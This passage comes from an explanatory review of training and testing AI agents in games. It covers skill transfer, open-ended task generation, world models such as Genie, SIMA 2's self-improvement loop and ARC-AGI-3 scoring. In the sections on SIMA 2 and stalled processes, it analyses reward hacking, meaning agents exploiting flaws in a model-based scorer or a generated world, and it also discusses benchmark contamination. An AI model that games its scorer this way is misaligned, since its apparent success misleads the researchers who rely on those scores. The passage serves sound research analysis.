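The paper also reports that RL caused no significant further decline. The loss in coding doubled, however, and the claim is fair for the average of the three tests only because maths scores partly recovered.

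None of this shows that games themselves damage reasoning. Any long period of specialised training can make a model forget other things, and most of SIMA 2's training consisted of copying key presses and mouse movements. Xie and colleagues saw a similar effect on a smaller scale. Their model's maths score fell from 47.7 to 38.0 when it learned to copy answers about Snake, but rose to 49.4 when it earned rewards for the same answers and had to reason its way to them. Liu and colleagues' smallest model improved by imitation, but the games it copied came from another language model and contained a lot of written reasoning.

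So the results depend more on what the model practises while playing than on which game it plays. Models that practised reasoning in words tended to get better at it. SIMA 2 mainly practised controlling a character, and as it gained that skill, some of its other abilities got worse.

### From a simulation to a robot

Controlling a character might be better preparation for controlling a robot. Roboticists already train policies in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without breaking. But no simulation is exact. Real rubber is a little stickier than simulated rubber, motors respond late, and the light changes during the day. A policy can come to depend on details found only in the simulation, and then fail on the real robot.

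The standard remedy is to vary the simulation at random, which researchers call domain randomisation. Each practice run uses different values for things like friction, weight, delay and lighting, and training looks for the policy that does best on average:

best policy = the one with the highest average return over all the simulated variations

If the variations are wide enough, the real world should be just one more of them.

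OpenAI's robot hand is the best-known example. In 2018 the company trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block to a series of positions, then ran it on a real hand. The hand typically managed 13 turns in a row before failing when the policy was trained with randomisation, but failed before completing one when it wasn't. Training with randomisation took about 100 years of simulated experience instead of three. In 2019 the hand solved a Rubik's Cube in about 60% of attempts, or 20% for the hardest scrambles, although ordinary software worked out which faces to turn.

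This history supports training a robot's policy in a simulation of that robot, though it is often cited in favour of games more broadly. OpenAI simulated one particular robot hand and varied the physics. Minecraft contains no robot hand, and changing its terrain won't teach a policy how real fingers slip. If commercial games help robots, they must do so more generally, perhaps by teaching a model how scenes change when something moves through them.

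### Can game recordings train robots?

In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested this more general idea. They recorded the screen, keyboard and mouse of people playing 31 games, and used 259 hours of the recordings. They also trained an inverse dynamics model, like VPT's but able to work across many games, and used it to label the actions in another 1,055 hours of gameplay from YouTube. They then trained a small vision-language model on this material, followed by robot tasks, and compared it with the same model without the game training.

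In LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, success rose from 84.8% to 96.6%. Nearly all of the improvement came from long tasks, where success rose from 54.2% to 93.6%. The original model already succeeded more than 90% of the time on the shorter tasks. In CANVAS, a simulated test of robot navigation, success rose from 75.3% to 83.3%.

The abstract of *D2E* reports the two best figures together, but they come from different models. One model trained only on the recordings with real key presses. It scored 96.6% with the arm but did no better than the original in navigation. The other also trained on the YouTube videos, and it scored 83.3% in navigation and 92.2% with the arm. The researchers suggest that handling objects requires precise examples, while navigation benefits from variety.

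Choi and colleagues also conclude that skills from games transfer effectively to real physical tasks. Their evidence is one experiment in which a real robot arm had to pick up a blue cube and put it in a white box. After 208 demonstrations, the original model succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts (70%) and each of the two game-trained models succeeded in 24 (80%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The simulated results are much stronger, especially for long tasks, but they only show that game recordings help a simulated robot. Giving a model the same amount of training on ordinary video would show whether the games themselves mattered.

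The argument that game data takes less work to collect is more convincing. Fourteen people made the researchers' full collection of 335 hours in a month. The researchers say DROID, a robot dataset of similar size, took 50 people at 13 institutions a year. Game data could therefore be worth collecting even if it is much less useful per hour.

General Intuition, a company that grew out of the clip-sharing service Medal, argues that gameplay clips can teach AI systems about space and movement in a way that text can't. In 2025 it raised about $134 million to build agents on that basis. The argument is plausible because people rarely write down how a doorway shifts across their view as they walk towards it. A game clip shows that shift, and the player's controls show what caused it.

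But the company has a commercial interest in the claim, because its access to Medal's clips is its main advantage over competitors. Players also tend to save their most spectacular moments, so the clips overrepresent rare events. The gain in navigation that Choi and colleagues found offers some independent support. To show that games are a particularly good source, researchers would have to compare the clips with as many hours of footage from cameras worn by people or mounted on robots.

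### Why not train on the work itself?

Someone who wants a model to write software can train it on software. Developers therefore have to weigh training on games against training on maths problems, programming tasks and practice with ordinary computer applications.

| Training task | Cost of practice | How to check success | Closest useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small generated games | Very low | A program applies the rules | Little, beyond puzzles and some spatial reasoning |
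| Large commercial games | High, since they run slowly and need licences | On-screen text or human judges | Moving and acting in a 3D world |
| Maths problems | Low | Compare the answer with a known one | Calculation and technical reasoning |
| Programming | Low to moderate | Run tests, which can miss mistakes | Software development itself |
| Computer use | Moderate, since each attempt needs a fresh copy of the application | Inspect the result, which is hard for open-ended tasks | Office work itself |

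Small games do very well on the first two measures. A program can produce unlimited Snake boards, judge every move and make the boards harder by lengthening the snakes. Xie and colleagues found that keeping the snakes fairly short raised their model's average from 60.6 to 62.3. But Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems, which are already mathematics, are also unlimited, automatically checked and adjustable in difficulty.

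Success is harder to verify automatically in large commercial games than in programming tasks. Programs usually can't check the game's state directly, as SIMA 2's developers found, while a programming task can come with tests that run in seconds.

Games are usually at a disadvantage on the remaining criterion, how closely the training resembles the intended work. The case for them is strongest where real practice is expensive or dangerous, as with robots, and where the work involves opponents or negotiation, which maths problems leave out. It is weakest for maths and programming, because developers can train models on those directly. Games might still add to that training, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the only model that already had intensive training in reasoning gained just 1.4 points. All the reasoning gains described here come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer,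 so they may not apply to the largest models.

A fair test would train each copy of one model on a different activity (games, maths, programming or computer use) with the same amount of computing time, then test every copy on all four. It would also show whether learning carries over equally well in each direction, such as from games to programming and from programming to games. The Gemini 4 Argon agents that killed the Ender Dragon give some reason to doubt that it does, because they played Minecraft by writing programs, and no experiment has yet shown a model learning to program at that level by playing Minecraft.

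## What is open-endedness, and can it supply tasks without end?

Most of the agents described so far practised tasks that people had chosen, such as obtaining the items DreamerV3 needed on its way to a diamond. Once an agent has mastered such a set of tasks, further practice teaches it little. Researchers who study open-endedness want a process that keeps inventing suitable new tasks as the agent improves, so that it could keep learning in a simulated world indefinitely. They have built several such processes that work for a while, but nobody has shown that one can keep going.

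### New, but not random

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a process as open-ended for an observer if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. These artifacts could be game levels, proofs or successive versions of an agent.

Suppose the observer has seen the first t artifacts and uses them to predict a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in that prediction and E the average over chance. Then the two conditions are:

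novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

learnable: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning now, then for any artifact, some later one would be harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence makes any given later artifact easier to predict. For example, someone who has watched 10 generated game levels might predict level 20 with an average error of 4 and level 30 with an average error of 6. After watching 15 levels, their errors might fall to 3 and 5. If both patterns continue for ever, the level generator is open-ended for that person.

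A television showing static fails the novelty condition. Once the observer has learned how the dots are distributed, no future picture is harder to predict than any other. A television that keeps switching to new channels, each with its own unrelated random pattern, fails the learnability condition. Every switch brings something new, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

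Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer as much as on the system. A system that designs aircraft might be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for an alien that already knows everything about flight. The observer's memory also matters. A person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget what a derivative is and find the article on the chain rule harder than it would have been before.

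Taken literally, the definition is strict, because a single artifact from which the observer learned nothing would disqualify the whole process. Hughes and colleagues also allow a process to be open-ended up to some time limit. A bigger difficulty is that the definition includes no standard for what is worth learning. The observer decides that by choosing which features of an artifact to predict, so a generator of wallpaper patterns could qualify for an observer interested in wallpaper.

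Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended by this definition, but narrow. Its successive versions found moves that surprised professionals, who then improved by studying those moves. Go is finite, so the novelty must eventually run out, though perhaps not on a human timescale. Hughes and colleagues consider current foundation models general but not open-ended, since a model trained on a fixed dataset can't endlessly surprise an observer who has learned what is in the dataset.

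### Does superhuman AI need it?

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that an AI must be open-ended to be superhuman across a wide range of tasks. People accumulate knowledge and technology by repeatedly inventing new things that others can learn from. An AI that outperformed people at everything would need this ability too.

They also argue that training on ever larger datasets is unlikely to produce this ability. What counts as new depends on what has already been produced and what the observer already knows, so the system has to keep adapting. A dataset could in principle teach this, but it would need to record how people arrive at discoveries, including their failed attempts, and people seldom write that down. They propose combining foundation models with a process like the scientific method, in which a system makes guesses, tests them against evidence and learns from the results.

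One problem with this argument is that it infers how developers must train a superhuman AI from what such an AI could do. A model trained on a fixed dataset might still make endless discoveries in use, if it had tools and a way to check its ideas. Hughes and colleagues accept something close to this, noting that new material in a model's prompt can lead it to combine ideas in new ways. The argument also depends on a human observer. A superhuman AI might make discoveries that no person could understand, and it would then fail the learnability condition for us while being no less capable.

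Their 2024 prediction that progress from passive data alone would soon plateau is hard to test, because developers have since added a lot of RL to language model training. Later progress therefore doesn't show what more passive data alone would have achieved.

In 2019, Jeff Clune made a more ambitious proposal, called AI-generating algorithms. Researchers would build a process that searches for an intelligent system instead of designing one piece by piece. One part of the process would discover neural network designs, another would discover how the networks should learn, and a third would generate the environments they learn in. Clune's main evidence is biological evolution, a simple process that produced human intelligence without anyone designing it.

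Evolution shows that such a process can work, but it took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. As far as we know, it produced human-like general intelligence only once, and bacteria have thrived without it. Clune expects researchers to find shortcuts, and in 2022 he argued that AI would go further by building on huge collections of human data. This change is sensible, but it gives up part of the original idea, because much of the intelligence would then come from people.

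David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard RL textbook, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems have used up most of the best human data. They add that such data can't contain discoveries people haven't made. They say agents should instead learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable consequences, such as a student's exam results for an AI tutor. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

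AlphaProof is a good example partly because a proof checker is very hard to fool, but most goals have no such checker. A tutor rewarded for exam results might teach only what is on the exam, and would have to wait months to learn whether it had succeeded. Silver and Sutton suggest that feedback from users could adjust which measurements count, but users can be wrong about what helped them.

Their argument for experience doesn't favor games, either. They acknowledge that agents such as AlphaZero learned from experience years ago, but only on closed problems with exact rewards, and that this success did not carry over to the messier goals of the real world. A game can provide the kind of experience they want only if something keeps adding new problems to it.

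### Rewarding novelty

One way to get new problems, or at least new behaviour, is to reward novelty itself. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed this idea as novelty search. They evolved simple neural networks that steered a virtual robot through a maze. An ordinary evolutionary method keeps the robots that finish closest to the exit and makes slightly altered copies of them. Novelty search ignores the exit and keeps the robots that finish in unusual places:

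novelty = average distance from the robot's final position to the k nearest final positions of other robots, past and present

In their 2011 experiments, the ordinary method solved a hard maze in only 3 of 40 runs. The maze had dead ends close to the exit, so robots that entered them scored well and the search got stuck there. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, because a robot in a dead end stopped being unusual once others had been there.

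Novelty search needs a small enough space of possible behaviours. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could score as novel by wandering off in any direction, and novelty search did hardly better than the ordinary method. The choice of what to measure also gives the search some information about the task. Measuring a robot's final position is useful in a maze, but measuring how often it turned left would not have helped.

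POET, which Rui Wang and others introduced in 2019, evolves the problems as well as the solutions. Its agents control a two-legged walker on terrain with gaps, stumps and steps. POET starts with flat ground and one agent, then repeats a cycle:

1. It makes small random changes to existing terrains and discards any that are far too easy or far too hard for the current agents.
2. It keeps the terrains that differ most from those it has already tried.
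3. It trains each agent on its own terrain.
4. It tests agents on one another's terrains and moves an agent wherever it does better than the one already there.

The last step was important. On flat ground, one agent learned to shuffle along with a bent knee, and more practice didn't correct this. POET moved a copy to terrain with stumps, where it had to stand upright to get over them. Back on flat ground, the copy learned a faster walk than the original ever had. Agents trained only on one of the hardest terrains failed to cross it, though POET's agents could.

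Hughes and colleagues explain that POET meets both parts of the definition for a while. Its random changes make new terrains unpredictable, but each change is small enough that a terrain's ancestors are a good guide to it. However, every terrain is made from the same few features, so POET will produce no new challenges once its agents can cross all of them.

### Choosing environments by regret

POET's filter for terrains that are too easy or too hard relies on limits that the researchers set by hand. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and others published in 2020, gets a similar effect from a comparison between two agents. Both attempt the same environment. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train, and the antagonist shows what another agent can achieve there. A third network designs the environments, and its reward is the difference:

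regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

Suppose the designer has three mazes to choose from, and a faster route to the exit earns a return closer to 1.

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A designer rewarded for making the protagonist fail would wall off the exit every time, and the protagonist would learn nothing. A designer rewarded for regret chooses the winding corridor, which the antagonist can solve but the protagonist still finds hard. When the protagonist learns to score 0.8 there, the regret falls to zero and the designer needs a different maze to earn more reward. In the 2020 experiments, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on random mazes when tested on difficult mazes drawn by people.

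Regret is the gap between an agent's return and the best possible return, but PAIRED has to estimate it using an antagonist that is also still learning. If neither agent can solve a maze, the estimated regret is zero, just as it would be if the exit were walled off. The designer then has no incentive to offer the maze, even though it might be the right next task for the protagonist.

Luck can also mislead the designer. Suppose the exit is behind one of two identical doors and an agent can open only one, so no agent can average a return above 0.5. If the regret estimate subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return over several attempts, that best return will usually be 1 and the estimated regret will stay at about 0.5. The designer could offer this maze forever without teaching the protagonist anything, because, as with the television that keeps changing channels,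 no agent can learn to predict the outcome.

### Billions of tasks, and a month of novelty

DeepMind tried a much larger set of tasks in XLand, a simulated 3D world introduced in 2021. A program varies the landscape, the objects and the goals, such as hiding from another player or bringing two objects together. The version used in 2023 to train DeepMind's adaptive agent, AdA, offered 25 billion variants, according to Hughes and colleagues. Training favoured the variants from which AdA could learn most at its current level.

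AdA gets several attempts at each task, and its weights don't change between them. Many tasks have hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. An agent can do well by experimenting on the first attempt, remembering the result and using it on the next. AdA did this in XLand tasks it hadn't trained on, often about as quickly as people. It had therefore partly learned a method for dealing with unfamiliar rules, which is closer to general ability than skill at any one game is.

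Even so, the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. AdA ran short of tasks that required something new, but it can't have run out of tasks altogether, because trying 25 billion at one per second would take almost 800 years. The number of variants is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, just as thousands of Minecraft tasks can share a handful of templates. Larger networks and larger sets of tasks both allowed AdA to handle a wider range of environments, which suggests that the limit came partly from the agent and partly from XLand.

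### Asking a language model what is interesting

XLand's training method and PAIRED both look for tasks at the edge of an agent's ability. A long list of tasks can contain many trivial variations at that edge. An agent that has learned to collect two pieces of wood can still measurably improve at collecting three, then four, then four while standing next to a cow. A method that selects tasks only by progress could spend all its training time on these.

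OMNI, which Clune and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a test of whether a task is interesting. A language model is given a list of tasks the agent can already do and is prompted to pick which of the others would be worth learning. Its training text includes a great deal about what people find new or important, so it can rule out tasks such as collecting a third piece of wood, which is much like collecting a second. OMNI then chooses tasks that the model rates as interesting and that are at the right level of difficulty. In Crafter, the simplified version of Minecraft, agents trained this way learned more of the worthwhile tasks than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by progress alone.

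OMNI still selects from tasks that people have defined. Its 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, has a language model write the program for each new environment, including the code that decides whether the agent has succeeded. In outline, the model reads descriptions of similar tasks from an archive, proposes something different and writes the code. Another prompt is used to check whether the result is really new. If it is, an agent trains on the task, and the archive records the success or failure for later use.

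OMNI-EPIC writes its tasks as code, which can describe almost any environment, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of terrain features like POET's. In practice, its tasks have to run in a physics simulator and suit the simulated robot that performs them. The code may also contain mistakes, such as a success check that passes an agent for standing still.

Hughes and colleagues call a component like this a proxy observer, because it guides the search on behalf of the people who will see the results. Older proxies were simple measurements, such as how surprising an event was. A language model's judgments are much closer to human taste. But people have been wrong about which ideas would be useful, and a model that has learned their taste will probably reject some of the same stepping stones that people would. Novelty search worked in the hard maze because it didn't reject behaviour that looked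 useless.

### Worlds made to order

Instead of writing code for a new environment, a model can generate the pictures directly, as Google DeepMind's Genie models do. These are world models like the ones inside the Dreamer agents, but they can create many different worlds from a description rather than imitating one game.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) describe Genie 3, a model that turns a text prompt into a world that a person or agent can explore in real time, at 24 frames per second. It generates each frame from the prompt, the earlier frames and the user's latest action, without an underlying map or 3D model. Users can also type in events, such as a change in the weather or a new character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call world models a "key stepping stone" to artificial general intelligence because they could give agents an unlimited range of environments to train in.

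Because every frame depends on earlier ones, small errors build up. Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, but its visual memory goes back only about one minute. If an agent leaves a building and returns after three minutes, Genie 3 may draw a different building. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also note that an agent can perform only a narrow range of actions, that the model has trouble with several independent characters interacting, and that most text is unreadable unless the prompt includes it. For training, the narrow range of actions may be the most serious limit, because a world that an agent can walk through but hardly change offers few tasks.

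Google opened Genie 3 to its highest-paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Its successor followed in October. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists sound, better physics, natural human movement and control by Gemini models among the new features. Gemini 3.8 Flash can watch a generated scene, divide a goal into steps, check in the images whether each step has succeeded, and change the plan if it hasn't.

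In Genie 4's worlds, details and the positions of objects can still change during long exploration or after many complicated edits, and complex physical interactions remain a research problem, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026). The article puts the limit on continuous use at about one minute, citing Google's own page, and says that Genie 3 now allows up to three minutes. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that a scene can stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. Since Genie 3's visual memory was one minute, the two-minute figure may refer to memory rather than session length.

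Both figures are far shorter than the roughly 20 minutes a proficient player needs to get a diamond in Minecraft. An agent can practise finding a door or crossing a stream in one minute, but it can't learn to gather materials for something it will build tomorrow.

Google has also used Genie 4 to simulate a real humanoid robot, Apollo, playing checkers. Mynavi News explains that Gemini 4 Argon divided the task into steps and passed them to Genie 4 as text while Genie 4 drew the scene. The robot in the video therefore moves as the text describes. Such a simulation could be useful for planning, but it doesn't show that an agent could learn to control Apollo's motors there.

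### SIMA 2 sets its own exercises

Google DeepMind tried to combine these elements in *SIMA 2*'s self-improvement experiments. Gemini models proposed tasks and scored the results, so the agent could practise without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

The loop starts with a Gemini model, which proposes a task that SIMA 2 can probably do from its current situation. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts, and the improved agent attempts more tasks. The model that sets tasks can also use the agent's results to focus on its weak points.

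The researchers first tested only the scoring and training, using a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, which they had kept out of SIMA 2's earlier training. At the start, SIMA 2 scored 50 or more on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds, it did so on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours. It had learned, for example, to put out a campfire and find a rain collector.

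That is a large improvement, but the scores came from the same Gemini-based scorer that SIMA 2 had trained on, so some of the gain could come from learning what the scorer rates highly. The researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of videos. This reduces the risk, but the agent's behaviour may have changed since those videos. Results from the programs that check ASKA's on-screen text would have been more convincing for the tasks they covered.

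The full loop, in which Gemini also sets the tasks, provides better evidence. The researchers asked Gemini to focus on skills needed to advance in ASKA. SIMA 2 had trouble with the game's crafting menu, which looks very different from the menus it had trained on, until Gemini gave it extra practice. A person then told the trained agent what to do at each stage of ASKA's technology tree. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The shelter is harder to dispute than a score from Gemini, but the person supplied the plan, and the researchers don't say how many runs they tried.

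They also trained SIMA 2 in worlds generated by Genie 3. The training tasks were set in cities and mostly involved finding things, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. Scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. The agent also improved on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes and included walking to a red mushroom. *SIMA 2* describes the result as the first preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model, an idea that goes back to Clune. "Universal" overstates what Genie 3 can do, since it supports a narrow range of actions and has one minute of memory, but what the agent learned in generated cities did help it in generated natural landscapes.

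The researchers say their agent could keep inventing and learning tasks endlessly, but their experiments don't test this. The ASKA agent improved on a fixed list of tasks and then progressed partway through a finite technology tree. To test for open-endedness, they would have to run the loop until it either stalled or produced skills nobody had planned for.

### Where the process can stall

A task setter can start repeating itself. Suppose it can produce 200 kinds of task and picks one at random each time. Its first 1,000 tasks would cover about 199 of the 200 kinds, and the next 1,000 would add only about one more. A real language model would pick some kinds more often than others, so it would take longer to reach the unusual ones and repeat itself even more. Showing it an archive of past tasks, as OMNI-EPIC does, reduces the repetition, but the archive doesn't contain possibilities in the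 game that the model has never encountered.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a foundation model trained on fixed data isn't open-ended. By the same reasoning, neither is a task setter built from one, unless something outside the model keeps giving it new information. The game ASKA did this by presenting new menus and objects as the agent advanced. Another learning agent could do it too, because each agent's best strategy changes when the others improve. Self-play produced a long series of harder opponents this way in Go and StarCraft II, though the agents in each series learned only one game.

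An unreliable scorer causes a different problem, which is worst for the skills the agent most needs to learn. Suppose a scorer passes 90% of successful attempts and 10% of failures. If the agent succeeds in half its attempts, 90% of the passes are genuine. If it succeeds at a new skill only 1% of the time, 1,000 attempts would give 9 genuine passes and 99 false ones, so the agent would train mostly on failures. If a trick regularly fools the scorer, such as stopping in front of a campfire with smoke in the way, training will make the trick more common. This is reward hacking, and a more inventive task setter would probably make it worse by sending the agent into situations where nobody has checked the scorer.

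In SIMA 2's loop, the task setter, the agent and the scorer are all Gemini models. They may all make the same mistake about how a game works, and then no part of the loop would correct it. Researchers can still catch the mistake by measuring something that depends on the game's rules.

A generated world doesn't provide that check, because its rules are only the world model's predictions. Suppose an agent in a Genie world has to find a red mushroom. It might learn that turning away from a patch of grass for long enough, then looking back, sometimes makes a mushroom appear. The scorer would then give it a high score for walking up to the mushroom. Nobody has reported this trick, but an agent under RL will tend to find any error that earns reward. Even without such tricks, an agent could learn the wrong lesson about how hard to push a door or how far it can safely fall.

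Better images make these errors harder for people to notice but don't necessarily remove them. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* similarly argues that convincing fake worlds don't mean an AI understands the real one. The SIMA 2 experiment can't rule out this problem, because Genie 3 generated both the training cities and the test landscapes. An agent that had learned to rely on Genie's errors would have found the same errors in both. Testing the agent in an ordinary game before and after its training in Genie would show how much of the improvement carries over to a world whose rules don't come from a model's predictions.

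## What does success in a game show about general ability?

Games also serve as tests, and developers often present a win as evidence of a model's general ability. But a model can win because it had access to a walkthrough, or because the software around it, called the harness, did the difficult part. It can also lose because the harness keeps deleting its reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with one harness and 99.9% on the same games with another.

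### Three things that distort a score

A model may already know a game from walkthroughs in its training data. That data can also include material from tests designed to rule out such prior knowledge, such as ARC-AGI. Earlier versions of ARC-AGI used coloured grid puzzles, which models receive as grids of numbers. When the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests, checked Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote "Green (3)" in its reasoning. The prompt hadn't mentioned that 3 stood for green or that the puzzle came from ARC-AGI. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI data in training.

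The harness can also make a large difference to scores, and *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that ARC-AGI-3 leaves the harness's design open. In a variant of the puzzle game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, which let it run Python code to search its history of moves. The Duke harness made no difference in another game, BP35, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with and without it.

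Finally, a model may get information that a human player wouldn't have. In October 2026, a developer had GPT-6 Astra play World of Warcraft without seeing the game. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, the developer says Astra finished the orc starting zone in 40 minutes without dying. It played on a private server and read the messages the server sends to a player's computer. It took the locations of quests and monsters from the server's database and wrote a program that planned routes with the server's navigation files.

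The harness, an open-source program called agent-wow, gave Astra no ready-made commands for moving or fighting, so Astra had to build them itself from a single prompt. That is impressive programming, but the server's files made it easy to find the way and recognise monsters, which is much of what a new player has to learn. The developer compares the database to the fan sites where people look up quests, although a player who uses a fan site still has to find the quest's location on the screen.

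### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo command and clicks on a cell. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make every game unlike existing video games. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter.

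The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level,

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by the median person among those who completed the level. Thinking doesn't count as an action. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level. The run ends if the model uses five times the human number. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels,

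game score = (s₁ + 2s₂ + 3s₃ + 4s₄ + 5s₅) ÷ 15

where s₁ to s₅ are the level scores and an unfinished level counts as 0. The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose one model matches the human number of actions on the first three levels and then gets stuck. It scores 6 ÷ 15, or 40%. Another model finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people do, and scores only 25%. A low score can therefore come from a model that worked out every rule slowly.

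When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. The designers kept only games that met this standard. Many individual testers still failed, and OpenAI estimates from the published logs of the public games that the average tester would score 48%. The average can be this low because the baseline for each level includes only people who completed it, while a tester who gives up scores zero on the remaining levels.

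There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. ARC Prize keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The public games are also easier than the private ones. Some newer studies, such as *VISTA* (2026), which gives models an image-based harness, use only the public games, so their scores aren't comparable with the official ones.

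### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50% (according to ARC Prize's April revision). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness and cites that score for comparison with its own result. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

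OpenAI had already explained much of the gap between the two harnesses in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its models generate private reasoning before each reply. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every action and kept only the moves and short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out the game again on every turn.

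OpenAI kept the private reasoning and, instead of deleting old material, used "compaction", which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model was better than its official score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, support the same conclusion. Those results are all for the same private games.

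| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction, while the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with no private reasoning than on the Standard harness with the maximum amount, so on this test, carrying information forward mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

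Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that can't think in private has to work things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. But human testers kept their own memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people. It is also less suspect than the Duke harness, because it uses general features of OpenAI's ordinary products, and nobody designed those features around a few of the puzzles.

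People often compare scores from the two harnesses, which is a mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95% with the company's own harness. If it used the public games, as most outsiders must, that score isn't comparable with the official 30.16%. The company is also advertising its product.

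### What Astra's score shows

Astra's score is good evidence that it can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world from little experience. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It kept a shorthand record of where things were, what each control did and what it planned to do next. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they solved a game.

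Counting actions makes a model look more efficient than it is, though, because it can think for any length of time between them. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. If that covers the 55 games in the set used for official scores, it comes to about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they finished.

A high score may also reflect practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes this is partly how models learned the earlier ARC-AGI tests, perhaps because developers generated many similar tasks and trained the models on the solutions. It made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones to make such practice less useful. But it can't inspect a company's training data, and a score alone doesn't show whether a model learns any new game quickly or has practised thousands of grid puzzles.

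Even without such practice, the games leave out a lot. They have fixed rules and goals, the same action always has the same effect, and people usually finish or give up within ten minutes. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

### Do language models fail at every new game?

Julian Togelius and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that current AI is nowhere near general game playing. They wrote that when a language model faces a game it hasn't seen, "the result is almost certain failure" (quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*).

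NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises the reasons. Agents trained by RL become experts at the exact game they practised, and changing the colours or positions on the screen can ruin their play. Programs that plan ahead, as chess programs do, need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most video games don't provide. Language models have learned from text and have little experience of acting and seeing the result. When they succeed at a famous game, they often depend on software built for that game.

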